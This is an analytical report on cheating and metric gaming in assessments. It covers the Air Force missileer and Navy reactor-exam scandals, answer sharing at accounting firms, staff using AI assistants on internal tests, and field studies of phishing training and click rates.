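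Investigators called the four junior officers at the centre of the exchange "the librarians", according to *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014). One text message included a photograph of a classified answer. Phone records showed possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. Some officers had cheated once and others many times.

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the country's nuclear missiles and bombers, said in March that the cheating would probably never have happened without these four officers (U.S. Department of Defense, *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials*, 2014). Fujii-Takamoto argues that the large number of other officers involved counts against blaming a few individuals, even though a phone lets one person send answers to a whole group in seconds. Because three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants,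 Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, thought they had more likely adopted the habits they found on arrival than invented them.

### What commanders tolerated

The investigators concluded that no commander had taken part in the cheating or known the specific methods. But Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership* reports that they found leaders had pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for those who might fall short. In a survey of missile officers, 60.2% agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behaviour, and 10.4% declined to answer. One officer called the squadron's leaders "just another generation of cheaters".

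The survey measured what officers believed about their leaders, so it doesn't prove what any commander knew. However, other findings suggest that helping on tests was widespread. Instructors at the Air Force's missile school in California had led some students to expect help on tests once they reached their bases. Senior leaders took the monthly tests together beforehand to check that they were fair, and crews suspected the leaders of helping each other. The leaders seldom went into the classroom during training and tests because they thought it would be disruptive.

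The work also encouraged officers to help each other. Two missileers in a control centre are supposed to work as a team. The senior officer is expected to stop a junior colleague from making mistakes, but giving the same help during a test was cheating. The investigators found that the Air Force had never clearly explained when help became cheating, and that crew commanders felt extra pressure to help their deputies. Engineers who review code together every day could have the same difficulty with an individual quiz, especially if they thought the quiz had little to do with their work.

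The Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom, and the head of the wing resigned. By early 2015, 16 of the missileers had received punishments that included a loss of pay, and most of the others had received milder ones.

### Did the officers need help to pass?

James said that the missileers "didn't cheat to pass" but because they felt driven to get 100%. Lowther (2015), a member of the investigation team, wrote in the review *A year later*, "None cheated to pass an exam." If this is right, the cheating distorted the scores but didn't hide any dangerous ignorance.

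The main evidence comes from a retest the Air Force gave its missile crews soon after discovering the cheating. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, 472 officers took it and 95.6% passed. A Pentagon spokesman described the pass rate as in line with past averages. The average score was about 95%.

A calculation shows why someone who knows that much might still cheat. Suppose an officer has a 95% chance of getting each of the 30 questions right, independently of the others.

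Chance of a perfect score = 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

Chance of passing (no more than three wrong answers) ≈ 94%

This officer knows enough to pass almost every test but would get a perfect score on only about one in five. Because commanders expected perfect scores, the officer had a reason to want help every time. Shared answers would rarely have made a difference if commanders had accepted a pass.

Even so, the claim that nobody needed help to pass is too strong. On the retest, 21 of the 472 officers failed, or 4.4%. An officer with a 4.4% chance of failing each of the 36 monthly tests in a year would fail one or two of them, and could not return to duty until he or she had retrained and passed another test. Shared answers would have prevented those failures as well. At Malmstrom, officers completed 2,181 T-1 tests in 2013 and failed only one. At the retest's failure rate, they would have failed about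 97.

That comparison is rough, because officers had much more help preparing for the monthly tests. They received a study packet, a practice test and a class on that month's topics, and both leaders and crews thought this was enough to reach 90%. The retest came without warning. Legitimate preparation must therefore explain some of the difference between one failure and 97, but nobody can say how much.

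The retest had a more serious weakness as evidence about the cheats, because the officers already under suspicion did not take it. Investigators may later have implicated some of the 472 who did, but the Air Force was mostly testing people whom nobody had accused. The test was a surprise, but these officers knew the results would get a lot of attention because the Air Force had just suspended 34 of their colleagues. The retest is good evidence that most missileers could pass honestly in those circumstances, but it does not show what the officers who had shared answers knew at the time.

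Wilson also pointed to an inspection at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in January 2014. About 320 crew members took a written test and 99% passed, and crews made no errors in 12 simulator evaluations. The simulator results are more convincing than written test results because crews had to carry out the procedures. But investigators had found no cheating at Minot, so these results are weak evidence about the accused officers at Malmstrom.

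A reporter asked James what the test was for if so many people could cheat on it without affecting operations. She replied that the retest had given the Air Force confidence that crews knew their jobs. So the Air Force was relying on a second written test to replace the evidence lost from the first. A rating of overall performance had not exposed the cheating either. PBS reports that a 2013 review called the nuclear force "thoroughly professional" while the cheating was going on.

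### Why the monthly scores did not reveal the cheating

Air Force officials first said the cheating took place in August and September 2013, according to Garamone in *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*. The Associated Press (AP) obtained Malmstrom's T-1 results under the Freedom of Information Act, and its analysis, published by West Hawaii Today (2014), seemed to contradict that account. Scores in those months were average or worse, and they improved afterwards.

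| Squadron | Month | Share of perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | August 2013 | 79% |
| 10th | September 2013 | 42% |
| 490th | October 2013 | 98% |
| 490th | November 2013 | 96% |
| 490th | December 2013 | 92% |
| 12th | October to December 2013 | About 90% each month |
| 12th | January 2014 | 62% |

A month after the AP's analysis, Wilson said that the cheating had continued until November, which helps explain the excellent results in October and November. The fall in January, when the Air Force exposed the scandal, would also make sense if officers had stopped sharing answers. But this does not explain the high scores in December, which came after the last known cheating.

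The tests also varied in difficulty. Brian Weeden, who served at Malmstrom from 2000 to 2004, suggested that the questions in August and September might have been harder than usual. At Minot, all 150 officers who took the test in December 2012 got perfect scores, but 30 of the 153 who took it six months later failed. Scores varied so much that a few dozen people using shared answers might not visibly change a monthly average. Only 67 of the 79 officers in the substantiated cases had received answers during the two years, some of them only once.

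Minot's 150 perfect scores should have prompted questions. Even if every officer had a 98% chance of a perfect score, all 150 would score perfectly only about one time in 20. The test may have been extremely easy, or instructors may have told crews what to expect. Whatever the reason, commanders could not have used the scores to identify who needed more training.

The statistical method that exposed altered marks in New York's schools would not have helped much at Malmstrom. Missileers were aiming for the top of the scale rather than a pass mark, and honest scores also cluster at the top when a test is easy. A company whose engineers nearly all score 100% on a comprehension quiz would likewise need a harder test, or another kind of evidence, to tell whether they knew the material well or had seen leaked answers.

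### Claims of cheating at other bases

The Air Force said it had found no cheating outside Malmstrom, but it had looked much less closely elsewhere. Investigators had messages from officers' phones at Malmstrom, while at the other bases they held interviews and focus groups, and the Air Force asked every crew member to report any knowledge of shared test material. None did, but anyone who had cheated would have risked their career by saying so.

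In March, reporters asked Wilson whether investigators had done more than question people at the other bases. He replied that they had followed the evidence and that no phone had linked the exchange to another base. The lack of a link would be expected even if officers elsewhere were cheating, because each base wrote its own tests, and a T-1 answer from Malmstrom would have been little help to an officer in Wyoming.

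Former officers told National Public Radio that there had been cheating at F.E. Warren. One of them, Edward Warren, said that officers could either accept the damage to their careers or join in and help each other, and that most joined in. Michigan Public, which carried the report, notes that the Air Force did not publicly acknowledge cheating at any base other than Malmstrom. A few people's accounts of their own service cannot show how common cheating was, but investigators found similar attitudes to testing at all three bases, and James heard about the demand for perfect scores at each. Cheating at the other bases seems likely, although nobody has produced evidence like the messages from Malmstrom.

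### The stolen exam answers at Charleston

The Navy trains reactor operators for its submarines and aircraft carriers at Charleston, partly on converted submarines with working reactors. Training staff on one of these vessels had to pass a written exam before they could serve as engineering watch supervisors. The sailors who cheated on it were experienced instructors with no responsibility for nuclear weapons.

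Burns (2014), in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring*, describes how the scheme worked. The exam had five versions, which the training unit used in a predictable order. The questions had barely changed since 2004, although written rules required frequent changes. Before 2007, someone whom investigators never identified took the master file of exams and answers from a Navy computer. Sailors called it the "Pencil Files" and shared it through personal email, compact disks and memory sticks.

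The file contained all 600 answers to the five exams. Candidates also received a "Pencil Number" that identified which of the five they were about to take. If the exams were equally long, this reduced the number of answers they had to memorise from 600 to 120.

Studying from a list of known questions isn't always cheating. Wilson explained that the Air Force officially gives its flying crews a "master question file" about operating their aircraft and tests them on it quarterly. Everyone there knows that a good score shows mastery of the listed questions. The Navy, by contrast, interpreted its results as if candidates had never seen the questions.

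The scheme lasted for at least seven years. It stayed within one training unit, and the people involved kept it off official systems. Admiral John Richardson, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, met each of the accused sailors and repeatedly heard that they had thought they were unlikely to be caught and that they found the work stressful. According to *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014), the Navy proved that 32 people on the vessel knew about the scheme. Seven of them said they had not reported it because they feared the consequences.

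The Navy cheating ended when a sailor told his superiors about it on 2 February 2014. Early accounts emphasised his integrity. In DVIDS's *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School*, Richardson says that someone had offered the sailor a chance to cheat and that he recognised this as wrong. The investigation report also found that news of the Malmstrom scandal a few weeks earlier had "increased his concern enough about being caught" to outweigh the influence of his peers. The Air Force's drug inquiry therefore led indirectly to the discovery of an older cheating scheme in the Navy.

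The Navy first thought 20 to 30 sailors were involved. Investigators conducted more than 950 interviews and implicated 78. By August 2014 Richardson had cleared 32 of them and was expelling 34 from the Navy. He had suspended the punishment of two others because their part was minor, and another ten were under criminal investigation. As in the Air Force, the staff who stayed on duty had to take another test, which Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor describes as a precaution.

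### What the two services changed

The Navy concentrated on protecting its exams by tightening the administrative and technical controls on access to them. Richardson said he was also taking steps to reduce the pressure on instructors and strengthen ethics training. The investigation report recommended several layers of defence, including changing questions, avoiding a predictable order and reducing motives for cheating. Changing the questions would have made the stolen file much less useful, but it would not have stopped the missileers at Malmstrom, who shared answers to tests that already changed every month.

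The Air Force made its tests more secure by moving the job of writing them from individual bases to the headquarters above them and changing how staff supervised test sessions. But James said that extra supervisors alone would have been enough only if cheating were the Air Force's sole concern. The larger reforms addressed how the scores were used.

The first of these was pass-fail grading. The pass mark remained at 90%, but the Air Force stopped recording individual scores. An officer who expected to get 28 of the 30 questions right no longer had a reason to find out the other two answers, though one who expected to get only 25 right still did. But without individual scores, commanders could no longer see whether an officer had barely passed, and outsiders could not have repeated the AP's analysis of perfect scores.

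Commanders still had to choose whom to promote, so they began to give more weight to performance in a full-size simulator of a launch control centre. Simulator exercises measure the job more directly than questions about manuals do, and they test the crew as a team. They are also harder to cheat on, because a crew that knows the scenario in advance still has to carry out the procedure.

However, simulators do not remove the pressure. Wilson said that missileers' existing monthly simulator sessions had "all evolved into evaluations". If promotion depends on simulator performance, officers may again avoid practising what they find difficult. The Air Force therefore tried to separate training from evaluation. Lowther reports that it replaced the monthly written tests with an additional simulator session in which a mistake could not disqualify anyone from duty.

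Wilson planned to hold formal evaluations on a separate 17-month cycle, copied from the Air Force's flying units. Officers would take an open-book test and a closed-book test, handle a simulated emergency, and then work a real shift while an evaluator watched. Each part covers something the others miss. For example, the closed-book test checks what officers must remember under stress, and the observed shift shows everyday decisions that a simulator may leave out.

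A company could organise its checks in a similar way. Engineers might practise diagnosing staged failures in an AI-built system every month, with a coach who does not report the results to their managers. A separate assessment, perhaps once a year, would decide who could approve changes. It would be difficult to keep the practice results private after a serious incident, when managers would most want to see them.

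#### Did the reforms last?

Lowther returned to the three missile bases a year after the investigation and interviewed more than 50 people. He found a "stark contrast" with his first visit and reported that the Air Force had carried out, or was carrying out, 98% of the recommendations from a separate programme to improve the missile force. It had also moved $160 million to the missile mission and funded more than 1,100 extra posts. This is evidence that working conditions were changing. But Lowther had helped investigate the scandal, and he relied on interviews and official accounts of progress. He did not search again for shared answers or compare what officers knew before and after the reforms.

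Some experienced missileers told him they worried that a new commander would move the money and staff elsewhere. Fujii-Takamoto had a similar concern in 2016 and recommended that the Air Force adopt a lasting method of examining its own organisation, so that improvements would not stall whenever its leaders changed.

The Air Force's previous attempt at reform gives some reason for this caution. In 2007 a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads across the country, and the Air Force lost track of them for 36 hours. A task force then recommended more frequent and better inspections, among other changes. Commanders faced tougher inspections without enough extra staff or money. Many current and former officers told Lowther that this scrutiny had helped motivate the cheating at Malmstrom.

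## Accounting firms' internal exams and the arrival of AI assistants

Auditors check whether companies' published accounts are reliable, and they take regular exams to show they know the rules. Since 2019, regulators have penalised several large accounting firms after hundreds of staff shared exam answers. Those auditors needed a colleague who already had the answers, as did the missile officers and naval instructors. An AI assistant can answer questions nobody has seen before, and in 2025 a partner at KPMG Australia used one to answer a question in a test about AI.

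### Why auditors take exams

American states license accountants and typically require them to complete 120 hours of further education every three years. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, describes how the American firm in the KPMG network applied this requirement. The firm set extra training to suit each auditor's work, and each online course ended with an exam.

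Auditors had three attempts at each exam. If an auditor failed twice, the firm notified whoever managed their performance. An auditor who failed three times had to repeat the course and could not do audit work until they passed. Auditors also understood that failing could reduce their pay. Unlike the missile officers, they gained nothing from a perfect score, so the incentive to cheat was strongest for those who might fail.

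Regulators also relied on this training. In 2017 the SEC found that KPMG had not properly audited an oil and gas company, and ordered the firm's auditors to complete at least 12 hours of extra courses. KPMG's auditors later cheated on exams for these courses, among others.

### Shared answers and altered pass marks at KPMG in the United States

KPMG auditors who had passed an exam sent images of their answers to colleagues, mostly by email, or gave them printed copies. Junior staff did most of the sharing, but partners who led audits also took part, and some asked their subordinates for answers. The SEC's order does not give the total number of people involved.

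Until November 2015, some auditors also used a simpler method. The web link to each exam contained the pass mark, for example "MasteryScore=70", and they could lower it by editing the number. Twenty-eight auditors did this at least four times. Some passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct. Random guessing would produce about that score on a test with four options per question, so these passes were no evidence that the auditors had learned anything.

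KPMG's leaders reported the cheating to the SEC and hired an outside law firm to investigate. Not everyone cooperated. One partner deleted text messages containing answers and encouraged the colleague who had sent them to do the same. Another denied sharing answers, although he had received them seven times and sent them three times in the previous eight months. The SEC later took action against individual former partners.

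KPMG paid $50 million, but the penalty also covered a second scheme. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspects some of each firm's audits. Senior KPMG staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential list of planned inspections for 2016. They then reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes, although KPMG had already issued its audit reports. The PCAOB had often criticised how KPMG checked banks' allowances for bad loans, but that year's inspections produced no such comments on the general allowance. After learning of the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits and found deficiencies in this area in six of them.

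Those ten inspections worked as an audit measure because KPMG had not been able to prepare for them. Advance notice could undermine Bodkin and colleagues' proposal to audit randomly chosen AI research projects. A team that learns early that its project is on the list can prepare for that audit while its understanding of other projects remains poor.

### Repeated warnings at Ernst & Young

Ernst & Young, or EY, had already dealt with one cheating scheme when the SEC penalised KPMG. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), more than 200 auditors had used a software flaw between 2012 and 2015 to pass exams with few correct answers, in some cases only one. After a whistleblower reported the flaw, EY disciplined staff and added warnings to its exams, but it added no controls to detect further cheating.

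Staff then turned to sharing answer keys. Between 2017 and 2021, 49 auditors sent or received keys to the ethics exams required for an accounting licence, and hundreds more cheated on continuing-education courses. After the KPMG penalty in June 2019, the head of EY's American firm warned all staff that sharing answers was highly unethical. Ninety-one auditors asked for, used or shared answer keys after receiving the warning.

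Many of those who cheated told EY's investigators that they had known it was wrong. Some blamed their workload. Others had repeatedly failed the exams, so some of the passes at EY went to people who had been unable to pass honestly. The Air Force, by contrast, said its missile officers had cheated only to get perfect scores.

The SEC criticized senior people at EY for how they handled its inquiry. On 19 June 2019, the SEC asked the firm about complaints of cheating. The same day, an employee told a manager that a colleague had emailed answers to an ethics exam. EY replied the next day without mentioning the tip and gave the impression that it had no current problem. Its senior lawyers knew about the tip by 21 June, and senior managers discussed the growing investigation in October, but the firm never corrected its reply. The SEC found out from the PCAOB in March 2020. EY admitted the facts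 and paid $100 million, twice as much as KPMG.

### Senior leaders who cheated at KPMG Netherlands

More than 500 people at KPMG Netherlands took part in sharing test answers between 2017 and 2022, according to Ho (2024). Most used email, but some took tests together. Marc Hogeboom, the head of the firm's audit practice, had subordinates sit with him and help while he took online tests in 2018 and 2020, according to the PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024). The chairman of the firm's supervisory board also had help from a staff member, who finished one test for him when he left for a meeting.

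The firm's training software recorded when people opened and completed each test, but the firm checked only that they had finished. Its training records could therefore be complete even if cheating was widespread. The firm knew about the KPMG penalty in the United States, and in June 2020 it learned that hundreds of people at an Indian service centre that supported its audits had shared answers. But it made almost no attempt to find out whether its own staff were doing the same until a whistleblower came forward in July 2022.

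By then the PCAOB was investigating, and the firm had twice told it that there were no signs of answer sharing. Hogeboom and the supervisory chairman sat on the boards that reviewed these statements, and both knew from their own conduct that the statements were false. Their involvement came to light in June 2023 after a second whistleblower report. The PCAOB fined the firm $25 million, the largest penalty in its history, and permanently barred Hogeboom from working for the firms it regulates. Neither the firm nor Hogeboom admitted or denied the findings. AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, required the firm to investigate the causes and introduce procedures for detecting shared answers.

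Answer sharing was a problem across the industry. Between 2021 and 2024, the PCAOB sanctioned nine firms over it (PCAOB, 2024). In June 2025 it fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million for failing to prevent misconduct by hundreds of people at each (PCAOB, 2025).

### KPMG Australia's test about AI

KPMG Australia was one of the firms that the PCAOB had sanctioned, and it paid $450,000 in 2021 (Ho, *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*). The firm introduced new policies and closer monitoring after widespread cheating between 2016 and 2020, according to *KPMG Staff Used AI to Cheat on Internal Exams, Partner Fined* (Tadros, 2026), the Australian Financial Review article that made the AI case public.

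The partner was a registered company auditor who took a compulsory course on AI in July 2025. The course materials recommended downloading a reference manual. HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reports that staff could consult the manual during the open-book tests but could not upload it to an AI tool. The partner uploaded it and used the tool to answer a question.

KPMG's monitoring system detected this in August. The firm had begun monitoring AI use in tests in 2024 and, according to its chief executive, Andrew Yates, found breaches "as soon as" it did. It fined the partner more than A$10,000, to be taken from future income, and required a retake of the test. Between July 2025 and February 2026, the firm found 28 cases, including the partner's. The other 27 people were managers or more junior staff.

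KPMG Australia runs more than 20,000 internal tests a year. If they are spread evenly over the year, staff took about 12,500 in those seven and a half months, and the firm detected AI use in about one in 450. The true rate could be much higher, because this figure includes only detected cases.

#### Who had to report the partner?

The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026), a republished Financial Times report, says that Australian audit firms do not have to tell the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), about this kind of misconduct. Individuals must report themselves to their professional body. The partner did so, and the body began investigating. A firm has to notify ASIC only if the professional body makes a disciplinary finding, according to Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI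 test, faces fine* (2026).

KPMG said it had voluntarily told ASIC about the cheating. However, ASIC told Senator Barbara Pocock that it had received no report of auditors cheating with AI before the Australian Financial Review covered the subject in December. ASIC contacted KPMG after that coverage, and KPMG then provided the information. Both statements can be true, but ASIC seems to have learned of the problem from the newspaper. Pocock called the arrangement "a toothless system".

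KPMG promised to check that staff reported themselves, and it introduced technology to block AI tools during tests. It also said it would publish the number of AI cheating cases with its annual results. The results announcement by KPMG Australia (2026) on 24 August did not include this number, although the firm may have published it in another document.

### What an AI assistant changes

In the earlier cases, someone had to get the answers, usually by passing the exam, before anyone could share them. An AI assistant can produce answers without that step. ICAS, a Scottish professional body for accountants, reprimanded a trainee who had used Microsoft Copilot to answer 27 questions in an employer's audit test in January 2025. The employer had expressly banned AI. The trainee was under severe personal pressure, and the disciplinary committee accepted that the trainee had not intended to deceive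 the firm.

Someone who cheats alone also has no witnesses to report it. Employees reported their colleagues at EY and KPMG Netherlands, and a sailor exposed the Navy scheme. Hogeboom needed subordinates beside him to pass his tests, and the second whistleblower report described some of those sittings. If he had used a chatbot instead, the subordinates would have had nothing to report.

New questions would have made the Navy's stolen answer file less useful, but an AI assistant can answer those too. Random selection and unfamiliar audit questions therefore no longer protect against cheating on a test that people take alone.

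Evidence of cheating is also harder to find. In the earlier cases, investigators could search work email and text messages, and deleting a message did not remove the other person's copy. A candidate can now use a personal phone to photograph a question on a work computer and get an answer from a chatbot, and the employer's computer would record an ordinary test with a good score. Starling Insights repeats a student's account, originally given to the Financial Times, of a friend who did this in a remote accounting exam.

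These changes make cheating easier, but that isn't evidence that more people will cheat. At KPMG Netherlands, hundreds of people shared answers by email, while KPMG Australia has found 28 people cheating with AI. These counts can't be used to compare how common the two kinds of cheating are, because the Dutch figure covers five years of misconduct that investigators examined in detail, while the Australian one comes from a few months of routine monitoring.

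### Limits of detection tools

KPMG Australia's monitoring caught someone who had uploaded a course document. Monitoring and blocking work best on computers the employer controls. A determined person can avoid them by using a second device, but they can still stop people from breaking the rule on impulse.

Software that looks for AI-generated writing has less evidence to analyze in these tests, because multiple-choice answers have no writing style and a correct answer looks the same whether it came from a person or an AI system. Written work provides more evidence. ICAEW, a professional body based in England, has published a disciplinary case about an apprentice who submitted a paper containing AI-generated material as their own work. But people can rewrite AI-generated text, and some honest writers' work will resemble it.

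False alarms become a serious problem when most people are honest. Suppose staff take 20,000 tests and use banned AI in 400 of them. A detection tool flags half of those 400 and only 1% of the honest tests.

| | Tests | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned AI used | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| No AI used | 19,600 | 196 | 19,404 |

Almost half of the 396 flagged tests were taken honestly, and half of the cheating goes undetected. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever cheating is uncommon and the tool makes even a few mistakes. An employer could reasonably ask for a supervised retake after a flag, but treating the flag as proof would punish innocent people.

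### The return to exam centres

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), the world's largest accounting body, introduced remote exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, with invigilators watching candidates online. It later decided that it could no longer protect these exams from cheating. Since March 2026, most candidates have had to attend an exam centre, with exceptions for medical needs and places without a centre, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026).

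City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, as saying that cheating systems were becoming sophisticated faster than safeguards could improve. The return to in-person exams affected only a small minority of students, since PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports that the vast majority already used exam centres. Other bodies had found AI use in online exams. Tax Adviser's *Disciplinary reports* (2026) covers a student accused of using generative AI in a business tax exam in November 2024, and Tax Adviser reported the same charge against a second student a month later. A tribunal found both in breach of professional rules.

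Staff at an exam centre can take away phones, check identities and watch candidates. That removes the easiest ways of using AI, but Brand acknowledged that people also cheat in person. Bureau of AI's *Top scorer on South Korea's tax accountant exam confessed to cheating* (2026) describes a candidate who said he had used a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI in both rounds of that year's exam. He answered 159 of 160 multiple-choice questions correctly in the first round. The cheating became public because he confessed in a YouTube video. Cheating this way was much harder than typing a question into a chatbot at home, so supervision probably still deters most people.

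Cost is a bigger obstacle to supervising internal tests than professional exams, because a qualification involves a limited number of important exams, whereas KPMG Australia's 20,000 tests a year include many short checks at the end of courses. The firm could instead ask people to retake a random 5% of tests under supervision, or 1,000 a year. If the average score fell sharply, the firm would know that its remote results were unreliable, although forgetting and nerves would explain part of the drop. An employee who takes two tests a year would have about a 10% chance of being selected each year, which is a weak deterrent, but the retakes would be a good way to estimate how reliable the results are overall.

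### Asking people to explain their answers

An oral exam makes it harder to use secret help because the examiner can ask about what the candidate has just said. An auditor who claims that a bank's allowance for bad loans is adequate might have to explain which evidence supports this, and then what would change if unemployment doubled. Someone who copied the first answer may struggle with the second question. The candidate and examiner should be in the same room, because an AI system could supply answers during a video call.

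The accounting cases include no results from trials of oral exams, so the argument for them here rests on how they should work. A 15-minute conversation after each of KPMG Australia's 20,000 tests would take examiners 5,000 hours a year, while questioning a random 5% would take 250. Short conversations also cover little of a subject, different examiners may judge the same answer differently, and confident speakers may seem to know more than they do.

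Junior staff would also find it hard to fail a senior leader in a conversation. At KPMG Netherlands, subordinates helped one cheat when he asked them to. Bodkin and colleagues' proposal for AI laboratories partly avoids this problem by having independent auditors ask the questions, but those auditors would need to know enough about the work to recognise a plausible wrong answer.

### Should the test allow AI?

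A reasonable objection to KPMG's rule is that staff could search the manual themselves but could not have an AI tool search it for them, although many would use such a tool at work. Yates referred to "the everyday use of these tools" when explaining why people broke the policy. *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, November 2026) reported that KPMG had tested AI agents as auditors and compared them with human accountants. If auditors will normally work with AI, a test without it may reward a way of working they no longer use.

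The objection is strongest when a test is meant to show whether someone can find information and complete a task. The employer should then set a realistic task and allow the usual tools. Banning AI would make that test less accurate, and someone who secretly used AI might be demonstrating a skill the employer wants.

Auditors also have to notice when an AI tool is wrong. HCAMag describes an A$440,000 report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the government with help from generative AI. The report contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment and cited academic papers that did not exist, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. To find these errors, someone had to check the references against the real judgment and literature. A good exam score achieved with AI would not show that a person could do this, because the AI might have supplied both the answers and the person's confidence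 in them.

The same distinction matters for people who oversee AI-built systems. An engineer who can explain a piece of code only by asking an AI model depends on that model to reveal its own mistakes. If the model also wrote the code, the same false assumption could appear in both the code and the explanation. A second model might help, but the engineer would still need to decide which one to believe when they disagreed.

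An employer could therefore use two tests. In the first, people would use their normal AI tools to review a realistic piece of work containing planted errors. The second would be a short, supervised test, without AI, of the knowledge they need to question the AI's output. It should leave out details that a competent professional would look up, because testing those would raise the original objection again. An auditor might be asked to recognise that a loan allowance looks too low, but not to recall the paragraph number of the rule.

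## Security training records and simulated phishing tests

Nearly every large organisation makes its staff take cybersecurity training once a year, and many also send them fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Real phishing emails trick people into harmful actions, such as typing a password into a fraudulent website. Two of the resulting figures can be mistaken for measures of staff competence: the share of people who have completed the training and the share who click. Large field studies have found little or no link between recent training and clicking. The click rate depends far more on which email an organisation sends.

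### Who asks for the figures

Much of the demand for security training comes from regulation. American law requires healthcare organisations to provide it, and European data protection law and the payment card industry's standard encourage or require something similar (Rozema and Davis, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, 2025). ISO 27001, an international security standard that auditors certify companies against, also calls for training. Some organisations train staff to satisfy insurance guidelines (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). The US health department recommends annual training and monthly simulated phishing for all but small healthcare organisations.

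The click rate also gives security chiefs a simple number to show the board. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) consider simulations hard to replace, both as a metric for these executives and as part of compliance. Employees can have something at stake too, because some employers cut off a person's internet access until they finish a course, and in the most serious cases people risk their jobs.

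### Better figures without better judgement

Ho and colleagues recorded how long staff at UC San Diego Health spent on the short lessons that appeared after they clicked on a fake email. Staff clicked a button at the end to mark the lesson as complete. When the lesson was a plain page of tips, staff completed 32.6% of the lessons, but only a quarter of the lessons stayed open for more than 19 seconds. Unless the timer missed some lessons, nearly a quarter of the completed ones took 19 seconds or less. In those cases, staff seem to have clicked the button as a formality. Ho and colleagues suspect that people also pay little attention to compulsory annual courses. A quiz at the end adds some evidence of learning, although staff may know the questions in advance or ask an AI assistant for the answers.

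Some people have filtered out the fake emails by their technical markings. KnowBe4, which sells training and simulations, explains in *Identify a Phishing Security Test* that its fake emails carry a label in the header, a part of the message that email programs normally hide. In *Create rule based on email header* (2020), a user of a Microsoft support forum asks how to filter messages by this label and is told it can be done. An anonymous post, *Because phishing your own employees is dumb…*, describes a rule that flags one university system's fake emails and can automatically forward them to the security team. An employee who used this rule would seem to spot every test without being any better at spotting a real attack.

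KnowBe4 recommends replacing the standard label with a custom one. The university system already had its own label, so a custom label is a weak defence against anyone who inspects a test email. These posts don't show how many people use such filters.

The evidence for other kinds of gaming is more indirect. Rozema and Davis point out that an organisation with a target click rate of around 2% could meet it by sending easy lures (the fake emails used as bait), but they do not identify one that did so deliberately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that a low click rate may mean the email was too easy or resembled an earlier exercise, according to AAPC's *Understand How the NIST Phish Scale Works*. Staff might also warn each other, and *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) describes splitting them into 30 groups to make this less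 likely. Such warnings would be useful during a real attack, but in a test they hide who would have clicked.

A click rate can also change by accident. At UC San Diego Health, a wrong setting once made the email system quarantine nearly all the fake emails meant for some staff, so they could not click on them. In other months, Microsoft's security software opened links automatically, which could have counted as clicks by staff. Ho and colleagues removed the affected data. An organisation that relied on its supplier's summary figures might not notice either problem.

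### Does recent training reduce clicking?

Ho and colleagues followed 19,789 employees through eight monthly phishing simulations in 2023. On average, 83.7% of staff were up to date with their annual training when a fake email arrived. If the training protected people, those who had just finished it should have clicked less often than those who had taken it many months earlier, especially since other research has found that scores on security quizzes fall back within four or five months.

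The researchers found no significant relationship between time since training and clicking. For every extra 30 days, the odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998, or almost not at all. People who were overdue for the training clicked about as often as those who had finished it within the past month. However, the study had no group that had never taken the course, so the researchers could not detect a benefit that lasted more than a year.

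Rozema and Davis randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company to one of two kinds of training or to no training. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months.

| | People | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video lectures and a quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures plus interactive exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |
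| No training before the test | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The quiz was a typical comprehension metric, but the people who took it clicked about as often as people with no training. Because the untrained group had only 462 people, the difference in click rates has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way. The study is good evidence against a large average benefit but cannot rule out a benefit of one or two points.

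Smaller samples can also mislead in the other direction. In their interim poster *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis reported that interactive training raised reporting by 37% in a sample of about 4,000 people. The full study did not confirm this.

### Lessons that appear after a click

Many organisations use "embedded training", which shows a lesson to anyone who falls for a fake email. Ho and colleagues randomly divided staff into five groups. Four saw different kinds of lesson after a click, and the fifth saw only an error page. Across all the emails, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the groups that received lessons. The effect was statistically significant but small. During the study, 56% of staff clicked at least once.

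An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that lessons made employees more likely to fall for phishing. The 15-month experiment involved 14,733 employees of a large company whose businesses included logistics and finance. Everyone received eight fake emails, and the researchers counted "dangerous actions", such as entering a password after clicking. Half the participants were shown an optional lesson after such an action. That half performed 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

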